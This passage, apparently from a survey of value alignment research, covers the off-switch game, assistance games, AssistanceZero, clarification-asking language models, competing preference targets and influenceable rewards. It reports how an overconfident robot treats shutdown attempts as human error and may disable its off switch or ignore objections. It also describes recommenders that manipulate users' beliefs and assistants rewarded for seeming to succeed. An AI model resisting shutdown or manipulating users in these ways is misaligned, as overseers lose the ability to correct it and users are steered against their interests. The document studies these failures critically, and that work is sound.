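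The incentive depends on the robot treating the off switch as evidence. If the robot expected the switch to go off at random half the time, like a power cut, waiting would be worth only 0.2. For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive:

incentive to defer = σ² × (sensitivity of the person's decision to the action's value) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

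The sensitivity is how much the probability of approval rises, on average, for each extra unit of value. The incentive grows when the robot is more uncertain or when the person's decisions track the action's value more closely.

### When the incentive disappears

The same calculation shows how deference fades as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect owner | Error rate above which acting is better |
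|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 45% |
| 0.90 | 3.10 | 3.60 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |
| 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0% |

This is reasonable when the confidence is justified. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

But a robot can be confident and wrong. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 but the robot's prior is 0.99, and the owner errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 3.91 and deferring 3.76, so it acts. Acting earns 0.4 on average, whereas deferring would have earned 2.18. Carey raised this objection in 2018, showing that errors in the robot's model of the possible reward functions can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the prior excludes the truth, the robot will interpret every attempt to stop it as the person's mistake.

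Learning can create the same problem. In an earlier example, a learner that mistook a commuter's lasting false belief for random noise reached odds of 24,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis. With those odds and the payoffs above, a robot would bypass any owner who errs more than about once in 19,000 decisions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They also concluded that an overconfident robot is hard to correct.

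The basic game also lets the robot learn only from the person's decision. If the robot could check for itself whether the owner needs the papers, it might do best to disable the switch, check, and then decide. If the owner errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 1.96 and a reliable check is worth 2.4. The paper acknowledges this limitation and leaves it to later work.

### What obedience costs

Milli and colleagues showed in 2017 that a robot can do better than an imperfect person's orders only if it sometimes disobeys them. This is a drawback of building a robot that always obeys, which a designer might prefer if uncertainty provides only a fragile reason to defer.

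Suppose the owner gives the wrong order 30% of the time, independently on each occasion. The owner has approved throwing away three identical piles of papers, but objects to the fourth. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.6 that such papers are rubbish, the four orders together raise it to 0.89. Throwing away the fourth pile is then worth about 3.0, so a robot that acts on its inference will ignore the objection.

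That would be a bad decision if the fourth pile contained a contract and the robot's model had no feature for contracts. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation shows that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about can keep making mistakes indefinitely. Obedience sacrifices some value to protect against such omissions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the person's orders or the robot's model are more reliable, and the robot cannot use that same model to determine which.

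### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very simple settings. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger game based on Minecraft. A person wants to build a particular house from blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies had considered fewer than 20 goals. A correct block earns one point and an incorrect block loses one, whichever player places it.

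An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, barely helped. Early in training, it mostly placed blocks incorrectly, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for the blocks it placed helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

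AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network has four outputs:

1. which actions look promising;
2. how much reward to expect from the current situation;
3. how probable each type of block is at each position in the finished house;
4. what the person will probably do next.

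The search uses the last two to simulate how the person might respond and how much reward each action might earn.

The researchers also needed a model of the person for training. Models that assumed near-optimal building predicted real players badly. One trained with PPO, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while people finished 42%. Models that only imitated recorded players were too slow, finishing at most 18%. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation and planning, which finished 44% and also predicted individual actions well. They trained it on 18 recordings of five people.

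They compared the resulting assistant with two alternatives modelled on how developers train language models. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, like a code-completion tool. The other also received fine-tuning on recordings of an expert human assistant. The table shows the results with the simulated person:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
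|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| With fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house alone and with three assistants, in varying orders. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. The way it learned from corrections impressed participants. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed others like them.

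This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work with real people and a huge number of possible goals. But the comparison did not include RLHF, which the researchers considered hard to apply to single moves in the game. Every goal was a house with an exact plan, so nobody was unsure what they wanted. The method also trains against a fixed model of the person, as in Fern and colleagues' version, so it does not work out how the person should teach.

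### Guarantees for repeated games

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues ask how well a person and an assistant can learn to cooperate without agreeing on a strategy first. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds, and then both see the reward.

Even with only ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, joint strategies. But each new signal that the assistant understands adds less than the one before, because it helps only with preferences that the existing signals serve badly. Problems with such diminishing returns have efficient approximate solutions.

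The paper uses this to construct learning algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed joint strategy would have earned. It proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. The average shortfall from the 63% mark shrinks as 1/T^(1/4) over T rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code for announcing changes of strategy, halving it takes only four times as many.

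The assistant can use any of a broad class of standard learning algorithms, but the person must follow a specific, fairly elaborate one that real people would not follow. The assistant also has to see the reward, so in practice the person might have to report how satisfied they are after every round. The result is therefore better evidence of what is computationally possible than of how well an assistant would work with ordinary users.

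### Language-model assistants

Language models make it possible to represent goals in words, but standard training can discourage them from acting on their uncertainty. In *ICPO*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) found that training on problems with checkable answers rewards confident, direct replies and makes models less likely to ask for clarification. They added ambiguous prompts to the training and rewarded the model for asking questions or expressing uncertainty. This improved performance in multi-turn conversations by 75% on average.

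In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) wrote that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents. They extended these games to goals that change during a conversation. A shopper might start by asking for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12, then add "no dairy". Their system uses a language model to propose goals, remove unlikely ones and rank the rest. It matched users' goals better than systems without explicit goal tracking in tests on shopping, household and coding tasks, mostly with simulated users. Neither its inferences nor its actions are guaranteed to be optimal.

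*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to the calculation in the off-switch game. The method, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answer to a question for each, and estimates how much the answer would improve the assistant's next action. The assistant asks the question only if the improvement outweighs the downside of asking.

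Acting first can be better than asking when mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose an assistant has a 60% chance of understanding a request, a correct response is worth 4 to the user, and having to answer a question or correct a mistake reduces that value by 0.5. Asking first is worth 3.5, while acting at once is worth 3.8 on average, because the user has to correct the assistant only 40% of the time. If a mistake were irreversible, asking first would be better.

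REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences on a household planning test, while a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did slightly better than a system that always asked. Ordinary reasoning agents asked for less clarification as they reasoned more. A language model simulated the user in these tests, but the simulator differed from REVOIR's internal model of the user.

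REVOIR reasons while it is running and needs no additional training. Laidlaw and colleagues propose going further and training a language model by having it play an assistance game. A second model would act as a user whose task is hidden from the assistant, and a third would judge whether the assistant had completed it. Because the judge would know the task, the assistant would gain nothing by merely convincing the user that it had succeeded.

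Developers already train assistants with simulated users, but not always in this way. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that most such work uses role-playing language models, and that earlier studies had not systematically tested how the choice of simulator affects an assistant's ability to work with people. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trained a small assistant with 1.5 billion parameters on a simulated user's own assessments of its replies. This worked better than using an external judge and took less computation. But this method rewards the assistant for satisfying the user, whether or not the assistant has completed the task, so it lacks the safeguard against deception in Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal.

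## Which of a person's preferences to infer

An assistance game assumes that the person has a single reward function for the machine to learn, but people often want incompatible things. Suppose Nina opens a video app at 10 pm, intending to stop at 11, but is usually still scrolling at 1 am. She says she wants to stop earlier. She also believes the late nights do her no harm, but might choose differently if she knew how much they affected her work. What she says, what she does and what she would do with better information each imply a different reward function.

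Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six targets that a machine could aim at:

| Target | What the machine tries to do | What this could mean for Nina |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Play another video whenever she asks |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by her instructions | Treat "just one more" as a request to stop soon |
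| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Keep the videos coming until 1 am |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Stop at 11, if the facts would change her mind |
| Interests or wellbeing | What is objectively good for her | Protect her sleep, even if she would rather watch |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | Depends on why she is staying up |

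Choosing a target is a normative assumption, so no amount of data about Nina's behaviour can settle it.

### Instructions and intentions

A machine that follows Nina's instructions leaves her in charge, but it can defeat their purpose if it takes them literally, as happened when King Midas was granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. Most researchers therefore want machines to follow the intention behind an instruction. Gabriel points out that this may require a good understanding of the language and culture that give the words their meaning.

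Even a machine that understood Nina perfectly would have to choose between her conflicting instructions. At 10 pm she says "don't let me watch after 11", at 11 she says "ignore that", and she means it both times. If the machine always follows her latest instruction, she can never commit herself in advance, but if it follows the earlier one, she can't change her mind. Gabriel adds that a clear intention may still be misinformed, irrational or harmful, and that a very fast machine could not wait for a person to form an intention about every decision.

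### Revealed preferences and engagement

Behaviour is easier to collect than considered opinions, and a machine can respond to it in real time, so most of the methods in earlier sections start from what people do. But people rarely face some important choices, such as those in an emergency, so their behaviour reveals little about what they would prefer in those situations. Gabriel also asks why revealed preferences should have any authority, since people make bad choices for many reasons, including addiction and ignorance. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because someone may click on a link that neither benefits them nor reflects their values.

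The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that people often choose for reasons other than their own benefit. Nina may stay up to comfort a friend out of duty, so her choice doesn't show that she wants more late nights. Sen later gave the example of a polite guest who leaves the last apple in a bowl but takes one when there are two. These choices fail the consistency tests of revealed preference theory, even though the guest has made no mistake.

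Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a platform that sincerely wants to please its users can be misled by their behaviour. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, which happens with probability p, the user moves on to the next post automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. After each post, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Until it has had enough, it gets an average value v from each post. Throughout the session, it loses W per post by not doing something else, such as sleeping. If the user visits at all, then on average:

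session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p × W/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the posts the reflective self wanted, and the second covers those the user scrolls through afterwards. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1:

| Feed | Posts Nina wants | Extra posts | Session length | Net value to Nina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting, with no impulsive pull (p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
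| Less interesting, with a strong pull (p = 0.80) | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Less interesting, with a stronger pull (p = 0.86) | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

The first two feeds produce sessions of the same length, but Nina gets five times as much from the first. If the platform increases the second feed's pull, her sessions lengthen until p reaches about 0.86. Beyond that point, her reflective self does better by never opening the app, so she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the pull varies, engagement is highest exactly where the user gains nothing.

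Long sessions are not always a bad sign, though. If the posts with the strongest pull are also more enjoyable, engagement and welfare can rise together for a while before they diverge. The platform cannot tell from session lengths alone whether welfare is still rising. Kleinberg and colleagues also had to decide which self's preferences to treat as the user's real ones, and they chose the reflective self's.

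### What a better-informed person would want

The economist John Harsanyi similarly held that a person's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind. This definition would let a machine correct Nina's false belief about sleep without imposing a goal on her. On a small scale, Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander assistant similarly corrected for players' false beliefs about the game.

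A machine that infers informed preferences cannot rely only on observed ones, because it has to predict choices that nobody has made. Gabriel, following David Hume, also notes that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal, including a cruel or self-destructive one. Harsanyi dealt with cruelty by excluding antisocial preferences, such as sadism and envy, from the calculation of social welfare. This exclusion is a moral judgement and does not follow from the definition of an informed preference.

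The philosopher Peter Railton proposed a different test in 1986, which asks what a fully informed and rational version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a dehydrated traveller craves milk, which would make his condition worse, while his informed self would want him to want clear fluids. With perfect self-control, Nina could keep the app and close it at 11. But her ideal self, knowing that the real Nina lacks this self-control, might advise her to delete it.

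Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extended the idea to humanity as a whole. He proposed that a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. The AI should act on these wishes only where they agree. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates the condition of knowing more with Fred, who chooses box A in the hope of finding a diamond that is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should give him box B.

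Fred's case is easy because he wants the diamond throughout and lacks only one fact. Nina's answer depends on how we idealise her:

- **More information.** She learns what late nights do to her work and decides to stop at 11.
- **More self-control.** She carries out her existing plan to stop at 11, even if her reasons for it are poor.
- **More time to reflect.** She realises that these are the only hours she has to herself, and stops feeling guilty about them.
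- **Closer to the person she wishes to be.** She gives up videos altogether and reads novels.

Proponents do not all use the same conditions either. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explicitly includes better self-control but drops the condition that people have grown up further together. Large changes to a person may also leave few of their original concerns. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about a mathematical game. A hunter-gatherer who had learned enough to care about that question might be a poor guide to what they wanted before.

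The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that a single, fully informed viewpoint may not be possible, because experiencing some lives can prevent a person from knowing what others are like. For example, someone who has experienced other ways of living may be unable to know what an Amish life is like for a person who is ignorant of the alternatives.

The order in which someone reflects on their choices can also affect which preferences they settle on. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage admitted to preferring a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences broke his own axioms of rational choice, so he considered a third, simpler choice and used his answer to reverse the second preference. Infante, Lecouteux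 and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reply that nothing shows this was the only correct order in which to reflect. Someone who started from a different choice might have reversed the first preference instead.

### Wellbeing, paternalism and adaptive preferences

A machine could avoid relying on these hypothetical choices by promoting what is good for Nina. Gabriel lists widely accepted ingredients of wellbeing, including health, security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. People disagree less about these than about which goals are rational, and researchers can collect evidence on what makes lives go well. Such a machine would also not help Nina harm herself.

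The main charge against it is paternalism. If Nina knows the facts and still prefers the videos, a machine that switches them off overrules her. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges" that steer people towards better choices, try to avoid the charge by aiming to make people better off as judged by themselves. Sugden (2018) argues in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’* that they switch between two interpretations of this phrase. Infante and colleagues suggest that calling a choice a mistake makes paternalism easier to accept. By contrast, a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate openly overrules a wish that is not a mistake.

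Defenders of a wellbeing standard reply that a person's own judgement may reflect what they have learned to put up with. The philosopher Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian brick worker who did not protest that women earned less than men for heavier work. Sen wrote, in a passage Gabriel quotes, that someone who has had little opportunity "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone more fortunate. If Nina scrolls because she works two jobs and has no friends nearby, a machine that gives her better videos will satisfy her preference without reducing the deprivation behind it.

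Some adaptation is sensible, however, and an outsider can easily mistake contentment for resignation. Elster distinguished adaptation that happens without a person noticing from a deliberate effort to want what is achievable. Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism by proposing to secure people's ability to do certain things and let them decide whether to do them. Someone with plenty of food can still choose to fast, unlike someone who is starving. By this standard, a machine could turn off autoplay, offer Nina a lock that she controls and tell her how the late nights are affecting her, but it would let her decide when to go to bed.

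### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

Economists who try to correct people's mistakes often assume that people have consistent underlying preferences. Infante and colleagues call this approach preference purification and argue that it relies on an imaginary "inner rational agent" trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

They cite an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug asked a median of $7.12 to sell it, while those choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Ownership seems a poor reason for such a large difference, but we can't tell from this which figure is wrong, or whether any true value exists. In another experiment, workers chose snacks to be delivered a week later, and picked unhealthy ones more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier.

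To test whether better reasoning would remove such effects, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has an ordinary person's tastes but unlimited knowledge, intelligence and self-control. In a cafeteria, the ordinary person takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much healthier the fruit is. If these facts do not determine which is better, SuperReasoner can also take whichever is more prominent without making an error. So a person who chooses inconsistently may have no underlying preference that better reasoning would reveal.

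Correction is more plausible in Nina's case than in the cafeteria, because she repeatedly tries to stop and fails. Infante and colleagues accept that a model with two competing selves may be reasonable for a drug user who keeps trying to quit. They also accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity is making a mistake. But they object to assuming that a reflective self always has a complete and consistent set of preferences.

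Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to measure welfare without an inner chooser. They define it directly in terms of choices. Roughly, option x is better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. Suppose Nina can stop at 11 pm, 1 am or 4 am:

| When she chooses | Her choice from all three | Her choice if 11 pm is not an option |
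|---|---|---|
| At 10 pm | 11 pm | 1 am |
| At 11 pm | 1 am | 1 am |

Nina never picks 4 am when 1 am is available, so stopping at 1 am is better than stopping at 4 am. But her choices between 11 pm and 1 am conflict, so the rule does not rank those two. Bernheim and Rangel consider a similar conflict over time. Some people would trust the earlier choice because temptation had not yet affected it, and others would trust the later one because a reward is hard to appreciate in advance. Choices alone cannot settle this, so Bernheim and Rangel accept the ambiguity unless there is a good reason to exclude one choice.

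This avoids inventing a preference but leaves the machine without an answer to Nina's main question. The machine can get an answer by discarding the 11 pm choice because her self-control was impaired, but that requires a judgement about which choices are mistakes. Infante and colleagues consider this version of the method similar to preference purification.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together and does not require an inner reasoner. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and identifies limitations in his alternative. Sugden still holds to his criticism and would prioritise people's opportunities over their welfare. Nina is a difficult case for that view too, because at 10 pm she wants to have fewer opportunities at 11.

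### Values that share no common scale

Some philosophers doubt that even a perfectly consistent person would have a utility function. Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy can conflict with no common measure to rank them. If he was right, there are no correct weights on these values for people to discover.

The philosopher Ruth Chang has developed an argument that shows why this matters mathematically. Suppose Nina has to choose between an hour of sleep and a call with her sister, who is free only late at night. She has thought hard about it and prefers neither. She prefers 65 minutes of sleep to 60, but she still does not prefer 65 minutes of sleep to the call. No utility function can represent these preferences. Since she prefers neither of the original options, they would need to have equal utility, but then 65 minutes of sleep would have higher utility than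 the call.

If Nina chooses the call half the time with or without the extra five minutes, a Boltzmann learner will wrongly conclude that five minutes of sleep is worthless to her or that her choices are nearly random.

One reply is that Nina does rank the options but doesn't know what her ranking is. However, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments that found people whose preferences really are incomplete. Another reply is that such people can be exploited. Nina might swap 65 minutes of sleep for the call, then swap the call for 60 minutes of sleep, and end up with five minutes less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that she can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down.

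A machine can represent incomplete preferences by keeping a separate score for each value, or by giving each option a range of utilities. Spizzirri (2026) objects in *The Specification Trap* that this only postpones the problem. When the machine acts, it has to apply some weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and it cannot ask about every decision. This is a serious difficulty for a content moderation system, where free expression and safety conflict constantly, but less so for Nina's app, which can ask her once each evening.

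Spizzirri combines Berlin's argument with Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be. He adds that a powerful machine changes the world in ways that alter what its original values mean. For example, Nina might consent to something only because the assistant has built an emotional bond with her. A designer who defined consent as explicit approval would not have anticipated this. Spizzirri concludes that no fixed specification is enough for a highly autonomous machine, but accepts that one is often adequate for a limited tool under outside supervision.

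### From values to the role of an assistant

Gabriel favours principles based on people's beliefs about value, the last of the six targets. A machine should not steal for Nina, even though stealing might be in her interest. Principles can combine several targets, for instance by letting Nina direct the machine unless this would harm someone else. They can also cover animals and the natural world, which her own preferences and interests may leave out.

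*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) finds Gabriel's definition of values too vague to apply. The paper instead defines values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are only a means to something else. A machine using this definition could ask Nina what she was looking for on a night she was glad to have stayed up. If she says closeness to her friends, the machine could suggest a call, which it would not have suggested from any record of her clicks.

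Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more limited target. They argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from their values and reasons, often differently in different situations. A machine should therefore follow norms suited to its role. For a general-purpose assistant, these would come from the ideal of a good assistant, who:

- does not presume to know the person's preferences with certainty;
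- helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best;
- understands the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets them develop without manipulation;
- respects other people, and may refuse to help harm them.

They argue that developers already do something like this. People who rate a language model's answers usually judge how helpful or harmless an answer is, rather than report what they want for themselves. The assistant still has to infer each user's preferences, but the norms determine how it uses what it learns.

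A reward function that adds up reward across all of Nina's activities can also give an assistant an incentive to steer her towards requests that are easy to satisfy, such as more videos. To address this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an assistant that has complete preferences within each activity but none about which activity she chooses. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

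Norms don't remove the conflict in Nina's case. At 1 am, respect for her autonomy favours playing the next video, while respect for her values may favour a reminder that she wanted to sleep. Spizzirri makes the same criticism of written principles, since an instruction to be helpful and harmless doesn't specify what a machine should do when the two conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the detailed standards for society to negotiate, which raises the problem of combining many people's views.

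### Utility as an approximation

People who use utility functions can accept much of this criticism and reply that a model need only be close enough to be useful. Bernheim and Rangel prove a version of this claim, showing that when a person's choices depart only slightly from the standard theory, ignoring the departures gives approximately the right measure of welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept scalar rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. The route choices in Google Maps fit this description well.

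Infante and colleagues allow an even more modest defence. They discuss a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor can adjust the answers to fit a utility function and use that function to choose the treatment. The economists who proposed this method admitted that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial. Infante and colleagues do not object if the doctor is only tidying the data to make a decision and does not claim to have found what the patient really wanted.

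How well this defence works depends on where the approximation is wrong. A utility function fitted to thousands of Nina's choices between comedies and documentaries might predict those choices almost perfectly. It would still be unreliable about when to stop watching, because her choices at 10 pm and 11 pm conflict. A designer can check for this by fitting several reasonable utility functions, such as one that gives more weight to her earlier choices and one that gives more weight to her later ones. If they all lead to the same action, it matters little which is correct, but if they don't, there is reason for the machine to leave the decision to Nina, preferably by asking her before she opens the app.

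## Values that change and values of many people

Asking Nina when she wants to stop, before she opens the app, helps only if the app hasn't already changed what she wants. Most of the methods described so far assume that a person's reward function stays fixed while the machine learns it. But people's preferences change, and a machine that interacts with someone every day may be one cause.

### Rewards that a machine can change

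*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP to cover values that change. The person has a cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects how they judge events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the machine's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

In their main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing the theories turns him into a believer, and leaving him alone turns him back. Each version of Bob would judge a day as follows:

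| What the recommender does | Bob as he is now | Bob as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 10 | −100 |
| Shows conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the recommender runs for five days and adds up the reward Bob reports each day. Leaving him alone gives a total of 50. Showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 on the first day and gains 100 on each of the other four, for a total of 300. The recommender therefore converts him, although he would have hated the idea at the start.

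Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ mainly in which version of the person judges the machine's actions. In one of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike a poet's life.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Convert Bob? | Push Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Yes | No |
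| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Yes |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the machine | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the machine may not alter how θ develops | No | No |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
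| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | No | No |

Final reward gives the machine the most freedom, because it ignores the person's earlier preferences. Initial reward can keep people from changing their preferences, although it seems safer. If Bob were already a believer when the recommender learned his preferences, the recommender would keep him a believer. Initial reward can also change people, as it does with Derek, who loses his original ambition because the machine serves it.

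The two objectives that leave both men alone are very cautious. Under ParetoUD, a policy is acceptable only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as the machine doing nothing. Converting Bob fails this test because his present self would score the five days at −500 instead of 50. Among the acceptable policies, the machine picks one that it cannot improve for one version without making it worse for another. But when the versions disagree as sharply as Bob's do, doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy. It is also often unclear what "doing nothing" means for a system built to make recommendations.

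Changing how far ahead the machine plans doesn't solve the problem either. Over two days, converting Bob earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20, so a machine with a short horizon would leave him alone. But a short horizon also encourages clickbait, which gets clicks today but loses the reader's trust later.

A better formula may not exist. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now but would be glad of it once energised. Her example has the same numbers as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two alike. If we think the trainer should nudge Diana and the recommender should leave Bob alone, we are relying on a judgement about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

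Current training methods make this choice implicitly. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained for long-term engagement roughly maximise real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF can resemble maximising final reward, because people judge a response after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or persuaded them.

### Choices that change the chooser

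People face the same difficulty even when no machine is involved. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone something they could not have learned otherwise and changes their core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time.

Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, describe two problems for anyone deciding whether to have a transformative experience. They can't predict well what it will be worth to them. And if they foresee that their preferences will change, it is unclear whether they should decide by their present preferences alone. Many parents, for instance, come to prefer having had the particular child they had. Sebo and Paul add that preferences about one's own preferences may change too, so asking what someone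 wants to want may not settle the matter.

*Choosing to be changed* examines Paul's answer, which is to decide on the basis of "revelation", meaning whether one wants to discover who one will become. This may suit someone choosing for themselves, but it gives an assistant little guidance on whether to encourage Derek unless the assistant asks him.

Another proposal is to consult the person after the change. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that manipulation can pass this test, as Bob's conversion would, and proposed that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this condition to long sequences of actions. Pettigrew has also proposed that people choose by a weighted average of what their different selves want. Carroll and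 colleagues see this as progress but point out that someone who reassesses the weights at every decision may make inconsistent plans.

### Evidence from people, recommenders and assistants

People's answers can change even when their preferences haven't. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the questions within and across sessions. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, more often when the choice was hard. Agreement between models fitted to different sessions also fell as the sessions grew further apart. Some people seemed to simplify their reasoning, while others' answers seemed to vary at random. A machine should probably ignore changes caused by fatigue and adapt to considered changes of mind, but it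 often can't distinguish the two from choices alone.

There is now some experimental evidence that AI systems shift people's preferences. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*) asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After five minutes with an AI, people were more willing to choose one next time, whether or not they had wanted one at first. In a 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

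Whether this is harmful depends on why it happened. Before the conversations, people expected AI to offer less emotional support than a person would. If the AI was better than they expected, some of them may have corrected a false belief, which would make their new preference better informed. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a more worrying change, because it affects how people experience each other. The study randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks.

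Other results are less alarming. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues, apparently the same 28-day study, in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers did not randomise how much people used it, so existing problems may have led them to use it more.

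Recommenders can also make a temporary change last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment in which a platform ran a campaign to promote social good. The campaign briefly changed what users engaged with, the algorithm learned from this and adjusted their feeds, and their engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The algorithm had treated behaviour that the platform prompted as evidence of what users liked.

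### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

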